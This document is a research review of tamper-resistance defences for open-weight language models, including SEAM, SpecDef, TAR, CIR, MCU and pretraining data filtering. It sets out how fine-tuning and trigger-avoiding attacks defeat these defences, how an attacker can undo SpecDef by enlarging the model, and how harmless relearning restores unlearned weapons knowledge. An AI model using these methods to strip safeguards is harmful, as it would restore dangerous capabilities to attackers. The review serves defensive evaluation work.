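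Kuo and colleagues found much less resistance in their version of SEAM. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples, a tenth of them harmful, and the attack succeeded on 73.4% of test requests, compared with 76.6% for the undefended model. When Wang and colleagues tested their version with the same share of harmful data, harmfulness was only 9.1%. The two teams trained the defence on different data and used different classifiers, so Kuo and colleagues may have had a weaker version. But any developer who adopted SEAM would also have to train it afresh, and it is risky to rely on a defence that depends so much on how it is trained.

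In May 2026 Kuo and colleagues also defeated SEAM and TAR with methods that involve no fine-tuning and so never triggered the defenses. Wang and colleagues had already reported that one such attack succeeded 98% of the time against SEAM, almost as often as against the undefended model. Extra training on more varied refusals reduced its success rate to 36%.

CTRAP, SDD and SEAM tested whether a model would answer harmful requests, mostly from general collections that cover subjects such as animal abuse. None of them tested whether a model had lost knowledge useful for weapons. A trap triggered by fine-tuning protects such knowledge only if an attacker has to fine-tune the model to get it. If the model still has the knowledge but refuses to share it, an attacker who gets past the refusal without fine-tuning has a dangerous, undamaged model.

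### Making all training unstable

SpecDef (short for spectral deformation), a method Rosati and colleagues present in their 2026 paper, instead alters a model's weights so that any ordinary training becomes unstable, whether the training is harmful or harmless. The alteration leaves the model's answers almost unchanged.

The method works by increasing curvature, which is how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the weights move. Take a loss with a single weight, w, that is lowest when w is zero:

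loss = (L ÷ 2) × w²

Here L is the curvature. One training step with learning rate η multiplies w by 1 − ηL. If L is 1 and η is 0.5, each step halves w, and training soon gets close to the bottom. If L is 1,000, the same learning rate multiplies w by −499, so each step moves the weight to the opposite side of the bottom and 499 times further away. To prevent this, the learning rate has to be below 2 ÷ L, which is 0.002 here.

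A model has billions of weights, and training usually uses one learning rate for all of them. Suppose the curvature is 1,000 in one direction and 1 in the direction that matters to the attacker. A learning rate of 0.001 keeps training stable in the steep direction, but each step then covers only a thousandth of the remaining distance in the other. Halving that distance takes about 693 steps, compared with one step at a learning rate of 0.5. If the curvature is much higher, the steps small enough to keep training stable are too small to have any effect. Rosati and colleagues observe that many language models learn nothing at learning rates below one millionth.

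Their general formulas show the same pattern. The bound on the number of steps grows with the square of L for plain gradient descent, and with the square root of L for the best method of this type under more favourable conditions.

Curvature can rise without any change in what the model does. For example, a model might multiply its input by a and then by b, where both are 1. If the developer changes a to 1,000 and b to 0.001, the output stays the same, but the model becomes extremely sensitive to small changes in its weights. Adding 0.001 to b now doubles the output, whereas before the change it would have raised the output by 0.1%.

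The layers of a language model are large grids of numbers, and their singular values measure how strongly they stretch an input in different directions. Rosati and colleagues prove that a layer's largest singular value, combined with factors from the rest of the network, sets a minimum for the curvature. In their main experiments, SpecDef multiplies the 25 largest singular values in each of five randomly chosen layers by a large number, α, then adds layers that cancel the effect on the output. The procedure runs once, before release, and takes under 15 seconds for ten layers of gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI's open-weight model with about 20 billion weights.

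Users who never fine-tune the model would hardly notice a difference. Even with α set to a billion, scores on MMLU and three other general tests changed by at most one percentage point.

To test resistance, Rosati and colleagues applied SpecDef to a Llama model after ELM unlearning, then fine-tuned it on WMDP biology questions to try to restore the lost knowledge. Without SpecDef, the model regained the knowledge within 20 to 120 steps, depending on the learning rate. With α at 10,000, every run at all five learning rates broke down after an average of 10 to 13 steps, and the broken models answered only about 20% of the questions correctly. The same value broke every run on gpt-oss-20b. Three optimisers designed to cope with uneven curvature also failed eventually, although with the most successful one, some runs did not break down until α reached 100,000.

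A multiplier that is too small can help the attacker. In another test, Rosati and colleagues trained ordinary Llama 3.1 on harmful questions and answers. At the lowest learning rate, the undefended model took 293 steps to pass a harmfulness score of 60%. With the multiplier α at 1,000, the score reached 67% after an average of 33 steps, although at least one of the three runs had broken down by then. Higher curvature can produce larger gradients, which speed up training as long as it remains stable. Every run broke down once α was a million, so a developer would have to test the setting on each model and for each kind of training.

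SpecDef also stops legitimate fine-tuning, as Rosati and colleagues acknowledge. If the hospital in Iceland fine-tuned its model, the model would break at normal learning rates and learn nothing at very low ones. The hospital could still use the published model, which SpecDef leaves working as well as before, but it couldn't adapt that model to write notes in Icelandic.

How much this resistance to fine-tuning matters depends on why people want the weights. People who need to run a model privately on their own machines still can, but those who need a specialised version lose the main advantage of an open-weight model and would probably choose an unprotected one. Henderson and colleagues similarly argued that restricting access to a model achieves little if an equally capable one is freely available elsewhere. Rosati and colleagues suggest that later versions might resist training only on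 certain kinds of data, but SpecDef doesn't do this.

### A limit on slowing training down

Rosati and colleagues also prove that a knowledgeable attacker can undo this kind of defence, at a cost that grows linearly with the size of the model they are willing to train. Let M be the largest singular value among the altered model's layers. By making the model at most about k times larger, the attacker can reduce that value to

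M^(1/k)

If M is a million, the attacker can bring it down to 100 by making the model three times larger. If M is a trillion, the attacker has to make the model six times larger to reach 100. Squaring M therefore only doubles the size that the attacker needs. Once the value is low enough, training works at its normal speed again.

In a test on a model with 360 million weights, SpecDef was applied to nearly all of the layers. Restoring normal training then required a model about four times larger with α at 100,000, about six times larger at one million, and about ten times larger at ten million. In the last case, memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes, which still fits on a good gaming computer, and each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. The defence itself had already increased the model from 360 million to 876 million weights, so every user would need more memory to run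 it. Protecting only a few layers avoids most of that increase.

The theorem gives an upper limit on the resources an attacker needs. A method that needs fewer might exist, although Rosati and colleagues consider this unlikely. The theorem applies to defences that slow training by raising curvature through the weights. Under standard assumptions, including inputs of limited size, Rosati and colleagues prove that a developer has no other way to raise curvature without limit. The theorem doesn't directly cover SEAM or CTRAP, which rely more on where harmful training leads than on how fast it can go. The attack still isn't easy, because the attacker has to understand what the developer did and use a larger model.

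### Accidental and unskilled tampering

Even a defence that an expert can defeat may prevent accidents, such as when a company fine-tunes a model on customer conversations without noticing that a few are harmful. Wang and colleagues found that when 5% of the training data was harmful, the undefended model's harmfulness rose to 27.5%, while the SEAM model's was only 5.5% and its general ability was undamaged. At the same proportion, Yi and colleagues report a smaller benefit for CTRAP, which reduced harmful answers from 4.7% to 1.7%. Kuo and colleagues' much worse result for SEAM is a reason to test the particular model before relying on this protection.

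SpecDef would prevent the same accident only by stopping the company from adapting the model at all. That might suit a developer who worries about liability, but it doesn't help the company, which wanted a model trained on its own conversations.

The case for a trap against fine-tuning is weaker when people mean harm but lack skill. It adds little protection once they have the weights, because they can download a copy in which someone else has recovered the capability, and Kuo and colleagues describe the attacks that avoid the trigger as simple and cheap.

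These designs make most sense for a closed model with a paid fine-tuning service, the setting Yi and colleagues had in mind. The company chooses the learning rate and keeps the weights, so a customer can't search for settings that avoid the collapse, edit the weights directly or publish a recovered copy. A trap could then catch harmful training data that the company's filters missed.

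## Whether more damage has bought more resistance

The third premise, that wider damage makes recovery harder, has to hold outside paid fine-tuning services, where attackers choose their own settings. The SEAM experiments gave it some support, but only for damage triggered by tampering. Damage already present at release is worse for ordinary users, so justifying it requires good evidence that the resistance is real.

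### How TAR rehearses attacks

TAR, short for tampering attack resistance, is a defence that paid heavily in damage at release. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* describes a training program that starts from a model after one round of unlearning and repeats this cycle 750 times:

1. Fine-tune copies of the model for 64 steps, as an attacker would, on various kinds of data.
2. Measure how much each attacked copy can still predict about weapons-related text.
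3. Work out which change to the copy's weights would make those predictions worse, and make that change to the original model.
4. In the same update, train the original on ordinary text and hold its activations there close to their starting values, to protect its other abilities.

Step 3 relies on an approximation. Any change to the original weights would alter all 64 steps of the attack, and tracing that exactly would take too much computing. The program treats the attack as a fixed shift that would be the same from any starting point. The whole objective is

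total loss = λ₁ × average loss after a simulated attack + λ₂ × retain loss

For biology and computer security, λ₁ was 4 and λ₂ was 1, so resisting the attack counted four times as much as keeping other abilities.

The main novelty was in step 2. Henderson and colleagues had rewarded a model for making the attacker's error as large as possible. When TAR's developers tried this, the error rose sharply during the first few steps of the attack and then fell again, so an attacker only had to keep going. TAR instead rewards high entropy, meaning that the attacked copy spreads its probability evenly over every possible next word. With this target, the simulated attacks eventually failed from the first step to the last.

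On Llama 3 8B, TAR lowered the WMDP biology score from 70.5% to 28.1%. After 26 attacks, most of them 500 steps long, the score averaged 35.2%, compared with 64.9% for RMU. TAR also lowered the score on MMLU subjects unrelated to biology from 67.3% to 54.7%. Across the versions for biology, chemistry and computer security, the average loss on unrelated subjects was 10.6 points.

The average over attacks overstates TAR's resistance, because an attacker needs only one attack that works. Six of the 26 attacks brought the biology score back above 50%, and one brought it to 68%, almost the undefended level. TAR was already known to be weak against attacks that train only a small number of weights, and it was also vulnerable to some learning rates unlike those used in its training. An earlier version of *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, from September 2024, claimed resistance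 to "thousands of steps" of fine-tuning, but the version published in 2025 claims hundreds.

TAR's developers also used it to protect a model's refusals of harmful requests, with much less success. The model's rating for conversation fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. After fine-tuning attacks, 63.9% of attempts to get harmful answers succeeded, compared with 72.5% without the defence.

### Heavily damaged models that still failed

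*TamperBench* gives the widest comparison of damage and resistance so far. Its main experiment used nine attacks on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights. Five of the models were defended versions of Llama 3 8B, including TAR, released by the defenses' inventors. For each model and attack, a program tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result among those that lowered the model's MMLU-Pro score by no more than 10%. A harmfulness score from 0 to 1 measured whether answers to dangerous requests were compliant, specific and convincing.

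The attacks succeeded on all 21 models, with worst-case harmfulness above 0.74 for each. TAR did best among the defended Llama models, lowering worst-case harmfulness by 14%, from 0.88 to 0.76. But before any attack, its MMLU-Pro score was about 0.18, 60% lower than the undefended model's 0.45. Of the 27 percentage points lost, 8 came from answers in the wrong format and the rest from wrong answers.

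The researchers also applied seven defences themselves, using the settings their inventors recommended. CTRL and T-Vaccine, which both modify a model's safety training before release, lowered the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from 0.38–0.46 to 0.07–0.09, no better than guessing on a test whose questions have up to ten options. Their average harmfulness after malicious attacks was still at least 0.70. SDD, which trains models to answer harmful requests with irrelevant text, and three other defences left harmfulness within 0.04 of the undefended models' level on both Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen3-8B.

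These results may be slightly unfair to the damaged models. The 10% limit applies to each model's own score before the attack, so an attack on a model that starts at 0.08 still counts as successful if the score falls to 0.072. Such a model may agree to help with a weapon but have nothing useful to offer. *TamperBench* makes this point about Qwen3-8B, which fell from 59% to 18% when the researchers lifted the limit, and TAR starts at 18%. Heavy damage may therefore have protected against misuse by leaving little ability to misuse. The experiment didn't show whether an attacker could first rebuild the general ability with ordinary training. If this is how the damage protects, the developer could have achieved the same by releasing a much weaker model.

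The results of tuning the defences fit the third premise badly. The researchers searched for better settings for Booster and for a version of TAR, on three models each. In five of the six cases, the defence did less damage with the tuned settings than with the recommended ones. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, for example, the loss in MMLU-Pro score from Booster fell from 0.14 to 0.08. Resistance often improved at the same time, though only against a weak attack with at most 64 steps and 2% harmful data. Under that attack, tuning Booster reduced harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the base version of Llama 3 8B. Tuning didn't help against full-strength fine-tuning, where harmfulness stayed at 0.82 or higher. At least some of the original damage therefore came from poor settings and added no resistance.

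All of this concerns refusal, which leaves the knowledge in the model. If a developer deletes the knowledge instead, the attacker faces a different task, and accepting collateral damage might do more to increase resistance.

### Unlearning that stops before the damage starts

Sondej and Yang argue that damage is worth less than nothing, because it is what makes unlearning fail.

They made Llama-3.1-8B unlearn facts from WMDP's computer security questions in 50 separate runs, then attacked each resulting model with the same fine-tuning. During every run they tracked the retain loss, the model's prediction error on text it was supposed to keep. Unlearning that happened before this error had risen by 0.1% survived the attack, but most of the unlearning after that point was undone. A 0.1% rise is far too small for a user to notice or for MMLU to detect, and Deeb and Roger had accepted models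 that lost up to 5% of their accuracy on retained knowledge.

The explanation starts from how a training step changes a layer. Roughly, the change is the product of two lists of numbers: the activations coming into the layer, and a gradient that shows how the layer's output should move. Most of what is in the activations is common to a great many sentences. Suppose the sentence to forget has activations (10, 1), where the 10 reflects things that all biology texts share and the 1 is specific to the dangerous fact. A harmless biology sentence has activations (10, 0). The effect of the change on any sentence is proportional to the overlap between its activations and those behind the change:

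effect on the dangerous fact: 10 × 10 + 1 × 1 = 101

effect on the harmless sentence: 10 × 10 + 1 × 0 = 100

The change damages the harmless sentence almost as much as the dangerous fact, much as forgetting one capital city disturbed others. This helps the attacker, because training on harmless biology corrects the error in the harmless sentence and, since the two sentences overlap so much, also restores nearly all of the dangerous fact. If the developer first removes the shared part, the change comes from (0, 1) alone and has an effect of 1 on the dangerous fact and 0 on the harmless sentence. The developer has to make a larger change to suppress the fact, but the attacker's training on harmless biology then has no error to correct.

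Collapse of Irrelevant Representations, or CIR, applies this idea to the MLP modules, the parts of each layer thought to hold most factual knowledge. It works as follows:

1. Write three short sentences for each dangerous fact, with as little harmless wording as possible.
2. Run the model on them and record the activations and gradients at each module.
3. Find what the sentences have in common, namely the average and the directions in which the recorded numbers vary most.
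4. Subtract those common parts, 24 directions from the activations and 36 from the gradients, and multiply what remains to get the change in the weights.
5. After each pass through the sentences, work out the common parts again. Stop when the prediction error on Wikipedia text has risen by 0.1%.

The method also trains on a retain set, and it uses an unlearning loss that pushes the modules' outputs away from their original direction.

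The attack followed Deeb and Roger's design of retraining the model on some facts and testing it on others. Sondej and Yang report that CIR lowered accuracy after the attack 80 times as much as the better of two older methods on biology, and 30 times as much on computer security. The ratios are large partly because the older methods had almost no effect. With a damage limit of 0.1%, neither lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point, so Sondej and Yang raised their limit to 3%. CIR took under three seconds of one processor's time per fact. In the computer security tests, allowing CIR up to 1% damage barely improved resistance.

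### Whether the damage causes the failure

The 50 runs don't establish that damage makes unlearning reversible, because damage builds up during a run and the damaging phase is therefore always the later one. Perhaps the facts removed first are the easiest to remove permanently, and the later ones would have come back even if removing them had harmed nothing else. Sondej and Yang found the 0.1% threshold by trial and error, as the highest value at which the pattern held, so the same runs can't also confirm it. All 50 runs used variants of CIR on one model and one subject.

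Another possibility is that accuracy had already fallen as low as the test could measure. Once a model scores no better than guessing, further unlearning can't lower its accuracy, so it can't show up as greater resistance. Sondej and Yang reply that the model's probability of writing out the harmful answer kept falling, which suggests that unlearning was continuing but not lasting. Their reply answers this objection but doesn't address the one about order.

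A better test would compare models that have forgotten equally but were damaged to different degrees. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, May 2026) comes close, with results for several methods on Llama-3.1-8B, with and without CIR. The table gives MMLU scores after unlearning and WMDP accuracy before and after an attack like Deeb and Roger's. "MLP breaking" is Sondej and Yang's unlearning loss without the filter.

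| Method | Security: MMLU | Security: before attack | Security: after attack | Biology: MMLU | Biology: before attack | Biology: after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.1% | 57.6% | – | 65.1% | 64.0% | – |
| RMU | 52.8% | 28.7% | 54.6% | 45.5% | 26.7% | 49.8% |
| RMU with CIR | 64.1% | 28.0% | 50.5% | 63.7% | 27.9% | 47.6% |
| MLP breaking | 61.8% | 27.3% | 55.8% | 58.7% | 29.9% | 58.8% |
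| MLP breaking with CIR | 65.0% | 20.2% | 37.2% | 64.8% | 22.1% | 29.7% |
| MLP breaking with CIR and MCU | 64.7% | 25.9% | 31.6% | 64.5% | 22.8% | 26.4% |

The two RMU rows are the most useful comparison. The model unlearned about the same amount with and without CIR, but plain RMU lost 12 MMLU points on security and nearly 20 on biology, while RMU with CIR lost less than 2. Despite the greater damage, plain RMU resisted recovery slightly less on both subjects.

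The same rows are evidence against a strong version of Sondej and Yang's claim. Removing nearly all of the damage improved RMU's resistance only a little, so the damage can't have been the main reason the knowledge returned. However, these models still exceeded the 0.1% limit, as their error on Wikipedia text rose by 0.6% to 1.0%. MLP breaking with CIR kept the rise to 0.1%, and staying within the limit helped a great deal, but its security score still climbed from 20.2% to 37.2% under attack. Part of that climb only brought the score back to the 25% expected from guessing. The attack restored 37% of the original model's margin over guessing on security and 12% on biology.

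Xiao and colleagues offer a reason for the remaining recovery. They measured how unlearning moved the model's activations in each direction and how much of the movement an attack reversed. Unlearning worked mostly through a few dominant directions, those in which activations vary most and which many texts share. Attacks often reversed over 90% of the movement in those directions and much less in the minor ones. In a simplified model of training, they derive

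share recovered ≈ 1 − e^(−c × variance × steps)

where c is a constant. Suppose c × variance is 0.1 for a dominant direction and 0.001 for a minor one. After 50 steps, the attacker has undone 99% of the change in the dominant direction and 5% in the minor one. Reaching 99% in the minor one would take about 4,600 steps.

By this formula, minor directions only delay the attacker, and thousands of steps can take little compute. Xiao and colleagues argue that recovery in these directions would stall even in a very long attack, because the corrections from different examples cancel out. Both arguments rely on training being approximately linear, but real fine-tuning is not.

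Their method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), removes the dominant directions from the activations before calculating the unlearning loss. CIR filters the change in the weights later, so the two can work together. With both, the attack restored only 20% of the margin on security and 4% on biology, and the MMLU score stayed within a point of the original. Removing the same number of random directions gave no such benefit. MCU did little without CIR. On security, RMU with MCU alone still lost almost 16 MMLU points and recovered to 53.9%.

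These methods suit facts better than skills or tendencies. CIR assumes that whatever many texts share is irrelevant to the danger, which is reasonable for a fact about one virus because such facts are rare. But skills such as debugging an experiment or finding flaws in code draw on patterns that many texts share, and the filter would protect those patterns. Sondej and Yang expect the same problem with tendencies such as deceptiveness. They tested 112 biology facts and 165 security facts, and estimate that real protection would require removing orders of magnitude more.

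### How far the weights have to move

The best evidence on the other side comes from small image classifiers. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) chose them because they could feasibly train a second model without the forgotten examples and use it as a standard for comparison. In the main experiment, a network was trained to sort 50,000 pictures into ten classes. The forget set was 500 unusual pictures of aeroplanes, which a network that had never seen them classified correctly only about half the time.

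Several unlearning methods lowered accuracy on the pictures in the forget set to about 50%, the same as for a network trained without them. Siddiqui and colleagues then fine-tuned the unlearned network on the retain set alone, which contained none of those pictures, and its accuracy on the forget set rose to nearly 100%. The network trained without the forget set stayed at 50%. Applying TAR on top of other unlearning methods added no resistance in this experiment.

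Resistance depended on how far unlearning had moved the weights, measured by Euclidean distance (the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every weight). When a method barely moved the weights, what had been unlearned came back almost completely. Methods that moved them further held up better. Siddiqui and colleagues therefore built methods to increase the distance. One adds random noise to every weight and then fine-tunes on the retain set. Another rewards distance while training on the retain set. Both resisted recovery much better than the earlier methods.

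They also found that the most resistant methods had the lowest accuracy on new pictures, which they call a fundamental tension. This seems to support the third premise and Roger's expectation that noise would do better than surgery. But the network trained from scratch resisted without any damage to repair, because it had never learned the pictures. So the trade-off may come from the methods, which scramble the weights and then repair them incompletely. The experiments were also limited to individual pictures in small networks, and forgetting 500 examples is a much narrower task than removing a subject from a language model.

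*Distance Is Not Enough* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, August 2026) challenged the use of distance, meaning how far a model's weights have moved, as a guide to resistance. (This is not the Chen team that built SDD.) The researchers added random noise to the MLP weights of Qwen2.5-14B, a language model with 14 billion weights, which moved it almost as far as their own unlearning method did. MMLU fell from 78.8% to 74.0%, but the WMDP security score fell only from 58.3% to 56.2%. When they fine-tuned the noisy model on harmless text, the security score didn't rise, because the model had forgotten little and so had little to recover. It would therefore have passed a robustness test that measured only recovery.

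This is among the most direct published tests of indiscriminate damage. The noise lowered general knowledge scores by more than twice as many points as security knowledge scores. This doesn't conflict with the result from Siddiqui and colleagues, who used noise five times as large and then repaired the network, although the networks are too different for an exact comparison. Moving a network's weights a long way matters little unless the change includes the weights that hold the target capability.

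Chen and colleagues propose a different measure, the forget-retain alignment gap (FRAG). For each weight they calculate

forget importance = size of weight × activity on forget text ÷ activity on retain text

retain importance = size of weight × activity on retain text ÷ activity on forget text

A weight of size 1 whose input is ten times as active on forget text scores 10 for forgetting and 0.1 for retaining. FRAG then compares the pattern of changes with both sets of scores:

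FRAG = cosine(squared changes, forget importance) − cosine(squared changes, retain importance)

A high value means the developer mainly changed the weights that matter for the target. Fine-tuning changes a weight in proportion to the activity at its input, so training on harmless text barely changes the weights that harmless text doesn't use, and edits to those weights remain.

They checked this on 30 unlearned versions of two small Llama models that had learned facts about invented authors. The rank correlation with the amount of text that attacks recovered was −0.78 for FRAG and −0.36 for distance, where −1 would be perfect prediction. Without the versions made by their own method, the figures were −0.74 and −0.10. FRAG mostly separates edits to a few weights from edits to all of them, and is much worse at ranking methods that make small changes to all the weights.

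### Damage that ordinary training repairs

In one result from Chen and colleagues, fine-tuning reversed the most common kind of damage. They used gradient ascent to make a Llama model with a billion weights forget some of the invented authors. This severely damaged the model, which scored 0.20 for usefulness, compared with about 0.60 for a model that had never seen those authors. One pass of fine-tuning on retained text brought usefulness back to 0.60 and more than tripled the amount of forgotten text that the model would reproduce.

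The same short training both repaired the model and recovered the knowledge. This fits the arithmetic of overlapping sentences, where damage to shared features creates errors that ordinary training corrects, and correcting them also restores the target knowledge. Such damage adds no protection, and it may make the attack easier by letting the attacker use harmless text that nobody would restrict. This mechanism also explains how RMU could do so much more damage than CIR without being harder to reverse.

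Other damage persists. Chen and colleagues' own method, forget-retain pruning, zeroes the weights that matter most for the target and least for other text. They tested it on the same small model, varying the share of weights removed. Extractable text, scored from 0 to 1, measures how readily the model completes the forgotten passages. The attack was one pass of training on retained text.

| MLP weights removed | Usefulness before attack | Extractable text before attack | Extractable text after attack |
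|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.544 | 0.163 | 0.219 |
| 3% | 0.408 | 0.062 | 0.100 |
| 10% | 0.143 | 0.038 | 0.064 |
| None (never trained on the forgotten text) | 0.593 | 0.060 | 0.059 |

Here more damage did come with more resistance. As the method removed more weights, less of the text was available after the attack, and the increase during the attack shrank from 0.056 to 0.026. On Qwen2.5-14B, the same method lowered MMLU by 12 points, and its security score stayed at 41.7% after fine-tuning on retained text, while RMU's returned to 55.2%. From these figures alone, a developer might reasonably conclude that the third premise is true.

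The last row of the table suggests that resistance doesn't require the extra damage. A model that never learned the text was at least as hard to attack as the one with 10% of its weights removed, and it was four times as useful. Neither model contains much of the text. Pruning more weights removes more of the target and more of everything else, but this experiment gives no reason to think that losing everything else adds to the resistance. On Qwen2.5-14B, fine-tuning restored about a third of the lost MMLU points while the security score fell slightly, so part of the damage could be repaired without bringing back the security knowledge.

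These tests used a mild attack with a single low learning rate, and RMU's apparent resistance in the comparison of ten defences vanished at higher learning rates. The attacker recovered more from every pruned model when the training data included forgotten passages. The facts about invented authors are also an easy case, since they were learned in fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger found that such facts are easier to remove than those learned in pretraining.

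Lasting damage can still protect by making the model less useful to an attacker, whether or not it hides the dangerous capability. An attacker who wants help with a complicated project needs a model that can reason and plan, so a model as weak as TAR's may not be worth recovering. This protection works only if the damage survives ordinary training and the attacker has no better open model to start from.

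A more promising kind of damage would remove things that the dangerous ability depends on and that take a lot of training to teach. Suppose that weapons knowledge takes 100,000 tokens to teach to a model that already understands biology, and that the underlying biology takes another 900,000. If both were truly gone, the attacker would need a million tokens, ten times as many as for the weapons knowledge alone. But a million tokens is a small amount of training, and the attacker could easily find the data because ordinary biology is in textbooks. To be a serious obstacle, the damage would have to extend to knowledge or skills that take a great deal of computing to build. And if unlearning had only hidden the biology, a few hundred training steps might bring all of it back.

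Testing this would require two models that score equally badly on the dangerous subject, one missing only the dangerous facts and the other also missing the underlying science. Researchers would then measure how much training each needs to become both dangerous and useful. None of the experiments above made that comparison. In most of them, the damage fell on whatever happened to share features with the target, which is what an attacker's training repairs first.

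## Paying with withheld data or extra computing instead

In the pruning experiment by Chen and colleagues, none of the damaged models matched the one never trained on the forgotten text. A developer might therefore do better to build a model like that than to damage an existing one. They could withhold the dangerous material before training, confine it during training to weights that are easy to delete, or use extra computing afterwards to rebuild most of the model without it.

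### Leaving documents out of pretraining

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on filtered text. Their filter has two stages:

1. A program searches every document for terms from a word list, which a language model compiled from the 24,453 documents in WMDP's biology forget set. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the total, go straight into the training data.
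2. A small classifier reads the rest and estimates how likely each document is to contain the unwanted knowledge. The developer drops those above a threshold. The classifier had learned from 198,184 examples, including ordinary biology, so that it would spare harmless text such as a leaflet about covering your mouth when you cough.

The strong version of the filter skipped the second stage and dropped everything the word list caught. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main part of pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final part that used better text. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately erred towards removing too much. Their filtering catches 98% of hazardous documents, but its precision is only 44%, meaning more than half of what it flags is harmless, according to *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025). The filtered models were trained on some of the remaining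 text twice, so that every model trained on the same total of 550 billion tokens.

The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. O'Brien and colleagues call the effects minor and saw no overall loss outside biology. They scored high-school and college biology separately and don't claim that there was no loss there. Neither score includes virology, which they left out because it overlaps too much with WMDP. Zephyr-7B's virology score collapsed after unlearning, but a virology student can't tell from these results how much worse filtering would make a model at the subject.

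The researchers attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the whole biology forget set twice, which took 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. They report that the filtered models resisted the attack throughout. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text didn't bring the knowledge back either, though it quickly undid representation rerouting, an earlier defence.

The attack took about 17 hours on two processors, so the computing required wouldn't delay an attacker for long. O'Brien and colleagues concede this and expect the shortage of good data to be the real obstacle. WMDP's questions and documents cost over $200,000 to make, and O'Brien's team estimates that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars on suitable text.

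A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone puts in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer only with the right scientific abstract. The filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt. Adding representation rerouting to the filtering stopped this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the passage could read it themselves, though this is less reassuring when the reader is a novice who needs the model to explain it.

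They also tried Roger's idea of training the model on false information about the subject. The false documents gave no convincing benefit beyond filtering, and further training on them often raised the filtered models' scores, possibly because the documents taught the models enough general biology to guess better.

### Why one attack took 126 steps and another failed after 10,000

In the comparison of ten defences, Rosati and colleagues pushed the same strongly filtered model past 60% in about 126 steps. The two attacks differed in almost every respect.

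| | O'Brien and colleagues | Rosati and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training material | Scientific text on the subject | 1,020 questions from WMDP itself |
| Amount | 10,000 steps, 305 million tokens | About 126 steps, or 756 questions |
| Test | Questions that are hard to guess from the options, and questions without options | 255 other WMDP questions |
| Result | Resistance throughout | Rise from 40.8% to 61.8% |

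Learning rate probably explains only part of the gap. O'Brien and colleagues used a rate between two that Rosati and colleagues tried. The 126-step result came from the higher rate, and the model reached only 47.6% after 510 steps at the lower rate.

The training material probably matters more. Training a model on WMDP questions teaches it patterns in how the questions are written as well as their subject matter. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on the biology questions, so they discarded questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The 47.6% result is barely above the 46% from choosing the longest option. Some WMDP questions also overlap in content, so training on one can reveal the answer to another.

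The 60% threshold supports the same conclusion. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training their unfiltered model once it reached about 50% on the full biology test. The attack by Rosati and colleagues therefore raised the filtered model's score well above that of a model trained on all the withheld documents. A few hundred questions can hardly have taught it more biology than those documents contain, so much of the rise must come from skill at the test.

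The 126 steps are therefore poor evidence that an attacker can quickly recover weapons knowledge from a filtered model, though they are better evidence that a low WMDP score doesn't last. The 10,000-step result also has weaknesses, since it comes from one learning rate and averages four attacks, while an attacker needs only the best one. A well-written set of questions and answers might also teach the subject with far less text than a collection of papers. One way to separate knowledge from test skill would be to train on the questions and then test without answer options.

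Other measurements are less favourable to filtering. Glarou and Jaggi's filtered model needed 100,000 tokens to catch up on medicine, about 3,000 times fewer than O'Brien and colleagues used without success. However, Glarou and Jaggi's model only had to predict medical papers, which it could do partly by learning their vocabulary and style, and that wouldn't help it answer factual questions.

### Filtering words instead of documents

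A document filter throws away a whole page because of a few sentences. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They tried to remove medicine and keep biology, as a harmless stand-in for removing weapons knowledge and keeping the science around it. Their classifier uses the text on both sides of a word, because "virus" may belong to medicine or to computing. When it flags a token, the training program can either let the model read the token without learning to predict it or replace it with a blank marker. Replacement, which they call removal, kept out more medical knowledge.

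They express the effect as a slowdown:

slowdown = computing spent on the filtered model ÷ computing an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well

The slowdown grew with model size. For the largest models, with 1.8 billion weights, it was more than 7,000-fold with token removal and about 30-fold with document filtering. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams, and one wrongly described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

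Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology, which is closely related to medicine, and had no effect on other sciences or on subjects outside science. In a separate test on smaller models, Rathi and Radford varied how much text each filter removed, from 3% to 50%. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering consistently reduced biology ability less than document filtering did. Some of the damage from document filters is therefore avoidable.

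An attack takes less than 7,000 times as much computing despite the 7,000-fold slowdown, because pretraining text is mostly about other things, while an attacker can train on medicine alone, starting from a model already trained on English and biology. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the 1.8-billion-weight models until they predicted medical text as well as the unfiltered model. This took 13 times as many tokens after token removal as after RMU, but only 1.5 times as many after document filtering. O'Brien and colleagues report a much larger advantage for filtering over earlier defences, more than tenfold, but the two teams again used different measures. Rathi and Radford tested text prediction, while O'Brien and colleagues tested factual questions.

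Resistance also weakened as models grew. Recovering the lost capability by training on medical text took a smaller fraction of the computing used in pretraining, though that fraction fell more steeply for RMU than for filtering. Developers who want to protect much larger models can't assume that the ratio of 13 will hold.

A model can learn to decline medical questions without knowing much medicine. After refusal training, the models with token removal refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model did, and they didn't refuse noticeably more ordinary requests. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think that the token-filtered models learned to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. If so, they would have trouble telling one unfamiliar subject from another. The filtered models were indeed worse at telling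 neurology from infectious disease, so a developer would struggle to make one discuss the first and decline the second.

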